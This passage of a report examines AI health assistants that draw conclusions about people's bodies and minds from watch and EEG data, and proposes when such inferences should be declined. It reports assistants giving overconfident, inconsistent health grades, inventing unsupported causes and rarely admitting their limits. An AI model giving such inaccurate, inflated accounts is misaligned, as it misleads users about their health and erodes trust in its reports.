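Google's Health Coach, which became available worldwide in May 2026, combines more kinds of information. Google lists sleep, fitness, nutrition, menstrual cycle, location, local weather and, in the United States, medical records. The coach uses Google's Gemini models, has a section on mental wellbeing, and comes with a $9.99 monthly subscription.

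Google's coach and ChatGPT can both offer unrequested observations. The coach displays what Google calls proactive insights on its main screen, and ChatGPT can send an update when it detects a new trend in a user's health data. So a user may learn of an inference only after the assistant has made it.

### From a weak signal to a confident story

A watch app has little data beyond what the watch records, while an assistant may also have the user's calendar, messages and past conversations. Weak evidence from several of these sources can combine into stronger evidence.

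A flag from SensorFM, Google's watch model, would raise the estimated probability that a study participant was above the cut-off on a depression questionnaire from 29% to about 45%. Suppose an assistant also notices that the person has cancelled several social plans, and that this is twice as common among people above the cut-off as among those below it. By Bayes' theorem, the second clue doubles the odds:

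odds after both clues = (0.45 / 0.55) × 2 ≈ 1.6

That corresponds to a probability of about 62%. The calculation assumes that the two clues are independent among people above the cut-off and among people below it, but often they are not. Someone with flu sleeps badly, walks less and cancels dinner, so the calendar would partly repeat what the watch already recorded. An assistant that treated the signs as independent would become too confident.

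More context can also make an assistant's answers worse. *Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) cites a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT tailored health answers to a user's religious identity and failed to recommend immediate care for a blood clot in the lungs.

An assistant also explains the data in fluent prose, which can hide how uncertain the underlying numbers are. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, describes an example in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026). ChatGPT rated his heart health as poor, based largely on his VO2 max, the most oxygen a person's body can use during exercise. Measuring this properly takes a treadmill and a mask, but the watch only estimates it. Independent researchers have found that its estimates can run low by an average of 13%, so someone with a true value of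 40 might see about 35.

When Fowler asked for a chart of his resting heart rate, the chart showed jumps whenever he got a new watch. The new sensors were the likely cause, but ChatGPT treated the jumps as changes in his health. An assistant could easily make the same mistake with stress. If it compared this year's heart rate variability with last year's, it might attribute a change caused by a new watch to a hard year at work.

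### The same question, different grades

Fowler's record contained 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. He asked ChatGPT for a simple score for heart health and longevity, and it gave him an F. It then offered a more useful score if he connected his medical records. He did, and the grade rose to a D.

Fowler's doctor disagreed, saying that his risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurance probably wouldn't pay for another test to prove ChatGPT wrong. The cardiologist Eric Topol called ChatGPT's assessment "baseless".

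When Fowler asked for the grade again several times, it ranged from F to B. ChatGPT failed to retain his age and sex across conversations and sometimes left out recent blood tests it had access to. Claude's grades varied less, from C to B−. OpenAI could not reproduce the swings but said that ChatGPT might weigh the connected sources slightly differently between conversations. Anthropic said that some variation is inherent in chatbots.

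Asking ten times and averaging the grades could reduce random variation, but the average would still be too low if every answer relied on the same underestimate of VO2 max. A letter grade for heart health also has no agreed definition, so the standard for a B can change from one answer to the next. Scores for stress, calm and resilience lack agreed definitions too.

This was one man's test of an early version. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* (2026) contrasts it with the good experience of a US health official's daughter, who has a rare disease. Fowler himself liked ChatGPT's charts and its answers to narrower questions, such as how his activity had changed after he had children.

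Pu and colleagues, at Duke University, made a more systematic check. They took 50 questions that patients had asked on a medical website and put each one to ChatGPT three times, in new conversations. They compared answers by counting the medical concepts, such as diagnoses and tests, that each answer added to the question:

overlap = concepts in both answers / concepts in either answer

Repeated answers from ChatGPT running GPT-5.3 had an average overlap of about 0.65. Since an answer added 6.7 concepts on average, two answers to the same question would typically share about five. The sources varied far more. When GPT-5.4 searched the web, repeated answers shared only about 17% of their cited pages.

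The researchers connected no personal data, so their study doesn't show whether OpenAI has fixed the problem that Fowler found. It does suggest that answers to ordinary medical questions are more consistent than his grades were. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) reports even better consistency for 15 questions about bird flu, each asked 30 times in its original wording and in five rephrased forms. But those questions have answers in public sources, while grading one person's heart requires a new judgement. The bird flu study also measured how similar the answers were as text, so two reports that differed only in the grade might score as almost identical.

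### How often an assistant admits its limits

Fowler wondered why ChatGPT and Claude didn't tell him they couldn't grade his heart. They did decline to estimate the age at which he might die.

Pu and colleagues counted how often an answer contained the words "I can't" or "I cannot" in a sentence about the model's own limits. They compared ChatGPT with the API, which developers use to build their own products on the same model.

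| Model | API | ChatGPT | Health in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 10.0% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.0% | 24.7% | Not tested |

The figure for Health in ChatGPT comes from a single answer out of 126, and its difference from ordinary ChatGPT could be due to chance. The count would also leave out an answer that told the user to see a doctor. Still, the model generation made a large difference, and OpenAI has released newer models since.

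Health in ChatGPT also asked the user for more information in 91.3% of its answers, compared with 54.0% for the same model through the API. Good doctors ask questions too, because missing facts can make an answer dangerous. But each question also invites the user to disclose more. For example, after giving Fowler an F, ChatGPT suggested that he connect his medical records.

Most researchers test models through the API because they can automate it, but its responses can differ from ChatGPT's. Researchers who tested GPT-5.4 only through the API would have seen admissions of limits far more often than ChatGPT's users did. Pu and colleagues want regulators to require companies to give researchers large-scale access to the version consumers use.

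### Tests on wearable records

Google has built several language-model systems for wearable data. *Toward Personalized Sleep Guidance from Wearable Data Using Language Models* (2026) describes PH-LLM, which learned from case studies written by experts and gives sleep and fitness recommendations. PHIA is an agent that uses tools to answer questions about a person's records. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *WearableQA* that PHIA's main objective test used simulated users and mostly required it to look up or add up figures.

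Lee and colleagues, most of them at Meta, therefore built a harder test from the records of 200 real people. Each record covers up to 500 days and includes 16 daily measurements, such as heart rate variability, sleep and average stress level. The records also include blood tests and demographic facts. Each of the 4,084 questions has ten possible answers, so guessing would be right 10% of the time.

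About two-thirds of the questions require calculation. For example, a model may have to find which two measurements rise and fall together most closely, allowing for a delay of up to three days. The rest require medical interpretation, such as judging what a combination of signals suggests about the person's health. A computer program worked out the correct answers from the data.

The 14 models scored between 19.6% and 72.9%, and most were below 60%. They were generally weak at deriving answers from the measurements. The stronger models did clearly worse when a question involved more than one signal, yet assistants are most useful when they combine signals. An agent that ran code could avoid many of the arithmetic errors, but it would still have to interpret the result.

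Even a perfect score would not show that a model declines to answer when it should. Lee and colleagues removed people whose data gave an undefined or ambiguous answer, so every question has a correct option and "the data can't show this" is rarely the right response. Real users ask many questions that can't be answered from their data, especially about their feelings. The models also must accept the recorded stress level, whether or not it matched how the person felt.

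Other tests have similar gaps. *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?* (Mirhosseini and Sefidgar, 2026) reviewed eight sets of test questions about people's own health data. Of the 27,801 questions that could be sorted by type, 99.5% asked for data analysis, such as an average, a comparison or a relationship between two measurements. Only 0.2% asked about data quality, such as whether readings were missing or wrong. A model could therefore do very well on these tests and still make the mistake ChatGPT made with Fowler's new watches.

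Some of the questions were faulty. One was about the number of days "today" on which the user had slept for 519 minutes or less. Another was about how stress affects workout performance, which the review classes as a question about correlation although it sounds like one about cause. If the stress score comes from the pulse, the workout may be affecting the score.

Mirhosseini and Sefidgar included only tests in which people ask about their own data, so their review can't show how models respond to a request like Tom's. The measurements in their review and in *WearableQA* don't include brain recordings, so the results apply to watches and similar devices. If an assistant received an EEG score, the decoder's errors would carry over into its answer, and it might add its own.

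### What the makers' terms cover

The published terms for these health features deal mainly with storage, training, advertising and sharing.

| Maker | Whom the terms cover | What the maker rules out | What the terms leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US users who connect health data to ChatGPT | Training models on synced data or using them to target ads | What ChatGPT may conclude about someone else from an uploaded file |
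| Anthropic | People who use Claude as consumers | Training models on users' health data | Which mental states Claude may infer from a connected watch |
| Google | Users of Fitbit and its successor, Google Health | Using their health and wellness data for Google Ads | Which moods the coach may infer and mention unasked |

Anthropic's *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy* (2026) defines health data to include diagnoses, vital signs, and other information that someone could use to infer a person's health, which could cover step counts and perhaps a calendar. Anthropic may use such data in aggregate to develop and improve its services. This need not conflict with its promise not to train models on health data, since a company can learn from statistics such as how many users connect a watch.

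The policy applies only where Anthropic decides how to use the data, as it does when someone uses Claude for personal purposes. If a headband company built its coach on Claude, its customers would probably need to check that company's privacy policy instead. Anthropic may use health data to investigate violations of its separate usage policy for customers.

Google says it judges its coach on safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalization. None of these is specifically about privacy, and personalization generally improves when the coach knows more about the user. *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a way to test health and wellness models. It also treats the use of personal data as something a good model should do well, along with clinical safety, reliability and avoiding bias.

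OpenAI has a safeguard against sending information to the wrong people. Before ChatGPT uses another connected app in a way that could reveal health data, such as by sending a training plan to the user's running partner, additional checks compare the action with what the user asked for. ChatGPT may also ask for confirmation. OpenAI tests these checks by having people try to defeat them.

That would help Ana if ChatGPT were about to send her records to a colleague, but not if the colleague already had them. OpenAI says the connected feature is meant for a user's own records, and advises anyone exploring another person's information to use a separate account, or a separate project with its own memory and uploaded files. This prevents ChatGPT from confusing two people's histories and suits a parent looking after a sick child, but Tom could follow the advice and still ask whether Ana is depressed.

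Health in ChatGPT seems to distinguish between the user and other people. Pu and colleagues selected it for all 50 questions, but it did not activate for eight, all of which concerned someone else's health. But ChatGPT as a whole did not refuse those questions, since the ordinary version had answered the same eight in the earlier round of tests.

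## Which inferences should an assistant refuse to make?

An assistant has good reason to decline to infer someone's mental state if the data cannot support an answer, or if a correct answer would wrong that person. In the first case, it should explain why the data are inadequate. In the second, it should refuse however accurate decoders become. Laws and published frameworks include parts of this approach, but nobody has adopted all of it. The four questions below, and every verdict without a named source, are this report's proposals.

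### Two reasons to decline

Suppose a shop owner uploads a recording from an employee's EEG headband and asks whether the employee stole from the till. No known brain signal marks guilt. At most, EEG could show that a picture of the till stood out for her, as it might for anyone who uses the till every day. The assistant should tell the owner this. If it said only that it couldn't help for privacy reasons, the owner might conclude that the recording contained the answer and look for another program to extract it.

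Tom's question, whether his colleague Ana's watch data show depression, is different. Watch data provide some evidence of depression, and later models will probably find more. But Ana hasn't told Tom how she feels, and she shared her data for a fitness game. The assistant should refuse and suggest that he ask her how she is. It can add that the evidence is weak, but that shouldn't be its main reason, because it should still refuse if a better model is released.

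Horiuchi (2026), in *Governing Mental-State Inference*, similarly distinguishes two dangers. On the "error pathway", an institution relies on a bad inference. On the "success pathway", an inference is accurate enough to expose a secret or make someone easier to manipulate. Better accuracy reduces the first danger but can increase the second. Horiuchi therefore argues that more testing cannot make a secret inference acceptable, and that strict privacy controls cannot make up for a clinical test that doesn't work.

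*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), which concerns models that infer beliefs and goals from people's movements, asks developers to consider whether a prediction could harm someone even if it is accurate, whether that person could seek recourse, and whether people generally know that such inferences are possible. The last two considerations weigh against Tom's request, because Ana wouldn't know about the inference and so couldn't challenge it.

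### Four questions that decide a case

- Whose data are they?
- What does the asker want to infer?
- How well does the evidence support it?
- What will the asker do with the answer?

The assistant should use the strength of the evidence to decide how much to claim, and the other three questions to decide whether to answer at all.

People can usually learn whatever they want about themselves. Someone asking about another person's data needs that person's agreement or a role that justifies asking, such as a doctor's. The inference can range from hours of sleep to religious belief. In Horiuchi's scheme, a heart-rate report becomes a conclusion about the mind only when someone treats it as evidence of anxiety, attention or mood. Evidence also has to fit the setting, so a decoder calibrated in a clinic may not be suitable for judging job applicants. The certainty needed depends on how the inference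 will be used, and a person reflecting on a bad week needs less than a manager deciding whom to dismiss.

Horiuchi proposes seven questions for regulators, which lead to a presumption of prohibition when a practice is secret or hard to refuse, concerns a core attribute such as mental health or political commitment, and is used for a major decision or personalised manipulation. An assistant usually has only the user's word about these conditions, whereas a regulator can demand documents.

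Consent is hard to verify. Suppose 100 people say that a recording is their own, and five are lying. Demanding proof would burden the 95 honest users and make them disclose more about themselves, but believing everyone would expose the five people the other recordings came from. A summary of sleep times would usually do those five little harm, but a reliable finding of mental illness could do a great deal. An assistant should therefore accept plausible claims when a lie would do little harm, and be more careful as the possible harm grows.

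### Four positions

One position is that an assistant may draw any inference to which the data subject has freely agreed, and no others. *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* (2026) observes that work on neurorights and emotion AI has asked who protects the data and where systems may operate, but not directly who has the final say over what an emotion means. It argues from the limits of measurement that if no sensor can settle whether a racing heart meant dread or excitement, the person's own account should prevail. The Council of Europe draft also gives people "meaningful control" over information about their inner lives. The difficulty with relying on consent is that powerful people can often pressure others into agreeing.

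Another position is that an assistant should refuse an inference only if it isn't scientifically valid. False inferences can hurt anyone, true ones often help, and researchers can test which are which. An assistant that withheld well-supported conclusions on moral grounds would also be imposing its makers' values on its users. But this position would allow Tom to use a perfectly accurate depression test on Ana.

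On a stricter view, an assistant should refuse to infer truthfulness, sexual orientation, political or religious belief, or the content of thoughts without consent, no matter who asks. An assistant can't check a user's story, and a persistent user can try many stories. A single mistake about someone's religion or sexuality could lead to prison or violence, so a fixed rule may be safer than judging each case. EU law partly takes this approach. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the act bans systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by their inferred race, religion, philosophy, politics, union membership, sex life or sexuality. Truthfulness and the content of thoughts are not on that list. But a fixed rule also stops people from asking about themselves and misses harmful inferences on other subjects.

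Finally, whether an assistant should refuse may depend on the context and on the asker's power over the person being assessed. An inference that is harmless between friends can lead to someone losing their job when an employer draws it, and people who depend on the asker can't freely refuse. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* gives this imbalance as the main reason for the EU's ban on inferring emotions at work and in education. But an assistant often doesn't know who is asking, and users can hide their purpose.

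### A user asks whether their own watch shows stress

All four positions allow an answer here because the data are the user's own, stress is not a closed category, and nobody else receives the result. The main constraint is weak evidence, since Garmin's stress score barely tracked how stressed the Dutch students felt.

Existing privacy laws mainly restrict what companies do with the data, not what users ask about themselves. Horiuchi would put voluntary self-tracking in the lowest of three tiers of duties if the data stay on the user's device and aren't shared. Continuous mood tracking would move up a tier and require explicit, renewable permission.

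The assistant can be useful without naming a feeling. It could write that the user's resting heart rate was eight beats per minute above usual on Tuesday and Wednesday, and that they slept an hour less. It could add that stress, alcohol, hard exercise or an approaching cold might explain this, then ask how those days felt. This fits *mind_call*'s (2026) description of the typical mental health assistant, which helps people reflect on patterns without diagnosing them.

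Models don't reliably stay within that role. In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to explain days on which US students had slept, moved or felt differently from their own recent pattern. Across 14,922 explanations, the models often described the change correctly but added a cause, such as stress or social withdrawal, that the data couldn't support. More data didn't reliably help. Instructions to stay within the evidence reduced the problem but didn't remove it. All three models were small, so leading assistants may do better. Zhu and colleagues recommend that systems separate observations, inferences and unknowns.

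### A user asks whether their own EEG shows depression

The assistant should say that a headband recording can't show whether someone has depression. The test group for depression in *NeuralBench* was too small to give a reliable error rate for a new person. The assistant can still check the recording's quality, ask what prompted the question, and suggest a standard questionnaire or a doctor.

Without a valid test, the assistant has no answer to withhold, so refusing is not paternalistic even when users ask about their own brains. If a valid test existed, all four positions would let the assistant tell the person tested the result, together with its error rate.

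Suppose a future test for depression had a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, and 30% of the people who asked about depression had it. A positive result would raise the probability of depression from 30% to 63%. The assistant should tell people with a negative result that one in ten of them would still have depression. Until researchers have measured the test's error rate on similar people with similar equipment, the assistant should say that the rate is unknown rather than use one from a laboratory study.

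It hardly matters today whether the file belongs to the user, because the answer reveals nothing about anyone's health, but it would matter a great deal if the test were valid. A company selling a valid test as a diagnosis would probably also need permission from a medical regulator, as the maker of the EarliPoint autism test did.

### An employer wants workers ranked by attention

An employer uploads headband and eye-tracking data from 40 workers and asks an assistant which of them pays the most attention. If the test is whether the inference is valid, the assistant should decline for now. Decoders can usually distinguish mental work from rest, but a ranking compares different people, whose signals also differ for reasons unrelated to attention. If the test is the workers' consent, every worker would have to agree freely, and some may fear the consequences of refusing. If the test is the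 employer's power over the workers, the assistant should refuse even an accurate ranking. A rule based only on closed categories would give no reason to refuse, because attention is not one of them.

*AI as IA* (2025) asks whether requiring employees or students to use a device that constantly monitors their attention would infringe their right to mental privacy. It probably would, because they would lose control over something they could otherwise keep to themselves, such as a moment of daydreaming.

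The law is less clear about attention than about emotion. In its non-binding interpretation, the European Commission says employers may not use AI devices to measure workers' boredom, or anxiety based on stress levels, unless boredom or anxiety would create a specific danger, such as around dangerous machines. Even then, employers may not use the data to judge performance. This interpretation would probably rule out ranking workers by attention, though attention is not obviously an emotion. California's ban covers attention scores from EEG but apparently not from gaze.

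UNESCO's recommendation is broader. It calls for workplace use of neurotechnology to be strictly voluntary, with prior consultation, joint decisions with workers, and a right to opt out at any time. It also covers eye tracking and heart rate variability when someone could use them to infer mental states, although a watch that measures pulse is not itself neurotechnology.

Older law can also apply. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Hungary's data protection authority found in 2022 that Budapest Bank had breached EU privacy law by using AI to analyse emotions in voice recordings, and ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions. Horiuchi's scheme, by contrast, might allow an openly announced attention score to affect promotions, but only if the score were validated for that use, independently reviewed and open to challenge by workers.

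The assistant should refuse to rank the workers but can still help the employer. It could examine whether interruptions or long shifts cause mistakes, or draft an anonymous survey. A drowsiness alarm that alerts only the driver would also be reasonable. Workers may want feedback on themselves, and the Commission allows emotion recognition for personal training if the results don't reach human resources or affect the person's job.

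A blanket refusal to interpret colleagues' feelings could harm disabled workers. A blind employee may ask how people in a video meeting are reacting, and an autistic employee may ask what a colleague's expression means. The European Commission counts such assistance as a medical use, which the EU ban permits. But it also says that therapeutic uses must involve certified medical devices, so it is unclear whether the exception covers a general-purpose assistant.

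The assistant could tell the blind user that two people are smiling and one is frowning. The Commission doesn't treat observing a smile as emotion recognition. An autistic user may need more than that, so the assistant could offer a few possible meanings without presenting any as fact or keeping a record about the colleague.

### A parent uploads a child's headband data

The parent wants to know whether the child concentrates during homework. If the test is validity, the assistant can't answer reliably from a focus score. If the test is what the data subject wants, a parent can speak for a young child, but a teenager's own wishes should count. If the test is power, the assistant should consider both the parent's control over the child and their duty to look after the child. Here too, the assistant need not refuse every inference about attention.

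UNESCO's recommendation supports children's privacy and their right to express their views. It allows neurotechnology for treatment and for other well-justified, scientifically proven uses that serve the child, such as helping with learning difficulties. It opposes using neurotechnology to improve healthy children's performance, which is close to what this parent wants. The Council of Europe draft recommends age-appropriate consent or assent when researchers or companies involve children. Privacy laws seldom restrict a parent at home, but a school that inferred pupils' attention in this way would break the EU ban as the Commission interprets it.

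When a parent asks about a six-year-old's recording, the assistant can explain its limits and discuss what makes homework difficult. If the parent suspects seizures or an attention disorder, the assistant should suggest seeing a doctor. But if a 15-year-old wears the headband to track sleep and a parent secretly asks about the teenager's mood, the assistant should decline to infer it and help the parent start a conversation with the teenager.

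### A partner's heart rate as proof of lying

A user uploads a partner's heart-rate log and says that a spike at 11 p.m. proves the partner lied about the evening. None of the four positions supports that conclusion. The partner hasn't agreed, truthfulness is a closed category, and the answer could make a controlling relationship worse. The inference is also invalid, because a fast pulse could just as well come from dancing, climbing stairs or a nightmare as from a lie.

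Describing the signal works well when the data comes from the user's own watch, but it could do harm when the log is a partner's. Even an accurate chart of the evening, or a list of activities that fit the spike, would give the user material for another accusation, so accuracy alone doesn't justify providing it. The assistant should explain why heart rate can't reveal lying and decline to analyse the log further. The law offers the partner limited help because privacy laws mostly bind organisations, though taking the log without permission may break other laws.

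If the assistant refuses, the user might turn to a less careful app that reports "87% deceptive". A good explanation of the refusal may help protect the user, because the same reasons apply to the app. A refusal without an explanation could make the app's verdict look like something the assistant was hiding. The risk of sending users elsewhere matters more when the assistant could have given a useful answer, which is another reason not to refuse people who ask about data from their own watches.

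### Police want a memory test read

Police might upload EEG recorded while a suspect viewed pictures of weapons and ask an assistant whether the suspect remembers the murder weapon. A larger P300 wave would show only that a picture stood out. Images reconstructed from brain activity wouldn't answer the question either. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct what people imagine, reports best accuracies of 78.3% and 83.2% on tests where guessing would be right half the time. Those results used several trials from cooperative participants, who imagined things the researchers had specified in advance. The review concludes that such reconstructions are not suitable as evidence of memory or intent.

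On present evidence, all four positions imply that the assistant should decline if the suspect is unwilling. They disagree about a suspect who volunteers in the hope of being cleared. If the choice belongs to the data subject, the assistant may describe what the recording shows and its limits. But if what matters is the power others hold over the suspect, agreement given in a police station is weak evidence of free consent, because refusing might look like guilt.

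The EU also bans systems that predict solely from profiling or personality whether someone will commit a crime. The European Commission describes these predictions as forward-looking, so the ban probably doesn't cover a memory test about a past crime. Human rights rules fit better, since the Council of Europe's rapporteurs would probably exclude a forced test.

The assistant should not say what the suspect remembers. It can explain the method to anyone, including the police, and help a defence lawyer check whether the suspect could have seen the weapon in the news, because neither reveals what is in the suspect's mind.

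### A researcher wants decoder code

Suppose a researcher asks for code to train a decoder on EEG from consenting volunteers. For a target such as sleep stages, all four positions support helping. The code reveals nothing about a particular person until someone runs it on that person's data, and research is how people learn whether an inference is valid. The assistant should write code that splits the data by volunteer, so that no one's recordings appear in both the training and test sets, and that runs a control on signals without brain activity.

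When a researcher asks for code to analyze volunteers' neural data, the assistant can't verify that the volunteers consented, and they may have agreed only to a different study. The Council of Europe draft says that rules for reusing neural data in research should respect the original consent. The assistant can ask what the volunteers agreed to and whether an ethics committee approved the new use. Some users may lie, but refusing everyone would mainly obstruct honest researchers, who could find similar code elsewhere.

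Volunteers' consent may be enough to justify a decoder for sexual orientation if the data subject decides which inferences are acceptable, but not if inferences about sexual orientation are ruled out altogether. The EU's ban on sensitive categorisation exempts labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, but a tool for classifying new people would do more than that.

The assistant should also consider who will use the decoder. Horiuchi doesn't expect providers of general-purpose models to validate every later use, but would give them more duties if they know of a specific foreseeable deployment. So if the researcher mentions that an employer will run the decoder on job applicants, the assistant should treat the request much as if the employer had made it.

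### A carer seeks a paralysed patient's wishes

If a carer asks an assistant to help interpret a yes-or-no decoder used by a patient who can't speak, refusing could leave the patient unable to communicate. A rule against reading thoughts without consent doesn't necessarily rule out helping. The patient can't consent aloud, but if the decoder works well enough, the carer can first ask whether they want to use it, and they can answer through the decoder.

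Suppose the decoder is right 80% of the time. The carer could ask the same question five times and take the majority answer:

probability of a correct majority = 0.8⁵ + (5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2) + (10 × 0.8³ × 0.2²) ≈ 0.94

Nine repetitions would raise this to about 98%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so repetition doesn't help if the patient misunderstood the question or the decoder tends to output "yes". The carer should also reverse the question and repeat it on another day. For a decision such as ending treatment, clinicians would need to check that the patient understands.

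When a system produces whole sentences, the assistant should not complete an unclear one based on what patients usually want. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026) recommends that users control when a speech decoder is active, and that developers measure how much of its output comes from prior expectations rather than neural evidence.

The Council of Europe draft recognises assistive uses as legitimate and recommends support for vulnerable adults who need help making decisions. Horiuchi would accept such support only if it lets people express their own will at the time. When a patient can't give any reliable signal, a rule that leaves the decision to the data subject might let a legal representative authorise decoding, but a strict rule on thought content would still forbid it. If a carer has only a pulse recording, the assistant should explain that a pulse can't show what the patient wants.

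### The assistant notices signs of crisis

A user asks for a running plan without mentioning their mood, and their watch data show two weeks of broken sleep and very little movement. *PULSE* (2026) describes an agent meant to detect such patterns in passive sensor data from cancer survivors and proactively offer emotional support. People who join a programme like that may expect observations they didn't ask for, but someone who wants a running plan may not.

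False alarms are a serious problem when software screens a large number of people. Suppose it checks a million users, one in 1,000 of whom is in crisis, with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It would flag 800 people in crisis and 49,950 others, or about 62 false alarms for every real case it caught.

The harm a flag can do therefore depends on how the assistant responds to it. Mentioning two weeks of poor sleep and asking how the user is doing would bother most people little, but sending police to their home or telling their employer could hurt them badly. The user's own words are much better evidence than a flag. If they write that they want to die, the assistant should respond immediately and help them reach crisis support, whatever they originally asked.

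Therapists in some places have a duty to warn others when a patient makes a serious threat. The case for giving an assistant the same duty is weaker, because it lacks a therapist's professional training and knowledge of the patient, and may not even know who is wearing the watch. UNESCO's recommendation makes an exception to its usual consent rules for life-threatening medical emergencies. That exception fits a watch that detects a cardiac arrest better than one whose data suggest despair.

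If refusal should depend on the data subject's wishes, users should be able to choose in advance whether they want observations they didn't ask for. If it should depend on whether the inference is valid, the assistant should mention only the readings until it has better evidence. If it should depend on who has power over the user, the assistant should share its observations with the user and not with anyone who has authority over them. A mental health crisis is not on the list of off-limits categories.

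The data Tom uploads about Ana might also contain signs of crisis. The assistant should still suggest that he ask her how she is. It would give that advice whatever the data showed, so the advice wouldn't reveal her condition.

### Where the positions agree

The four positions agree on many of these cases partly because the evidence is still weak. With better decoders, they would disagree more, especially about requests like Tom's and the employer's.

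| Request | Suggested answer | Shared by all four positions? | What they dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom asks whether Ana is depressed | Refuse and suggest that he ask her | Disputed | Whether an accurate test would justify an answer |
| Own watch and stress | Describe the readings and possible causes | Shared | Nothing substantial |
| Own EEG and depression | Explain that the file can't show it | Shared | Nothing substantial |
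| Employer's attention ranking | Refuse, and offer help that doesn't score individuals | Disputed | Whether accuracy would be enough; attention is not a closed category |
| Child's headband data | Explain the limits; refuse to read a teenager's mood in secret | Disputed | How far a parent may decide for a child |
| Partner's heart rate and lying | Explain that it proves nothing; decline further analysis | Shared on lying | Whether to describe the log |
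| Police memory test | Decline to say what the suspect remembers | Shared if the suspect is unwilling, on present evidence | What to do if the suspect volunteers |
| Researcher's decoder code | Help, and include sound tests | Shared for targets such as sleep | Decoders for closed categories |
| Paralysed patient's wishes | Help the patient answer | Shared if the patient can agree | Patients who can't give a reliable signal |
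| Unasked signs of crisis | Respond to the user's words; mention worrying readings gently | Shared for the user's own words | Acting on sensor data alone; contacting others |
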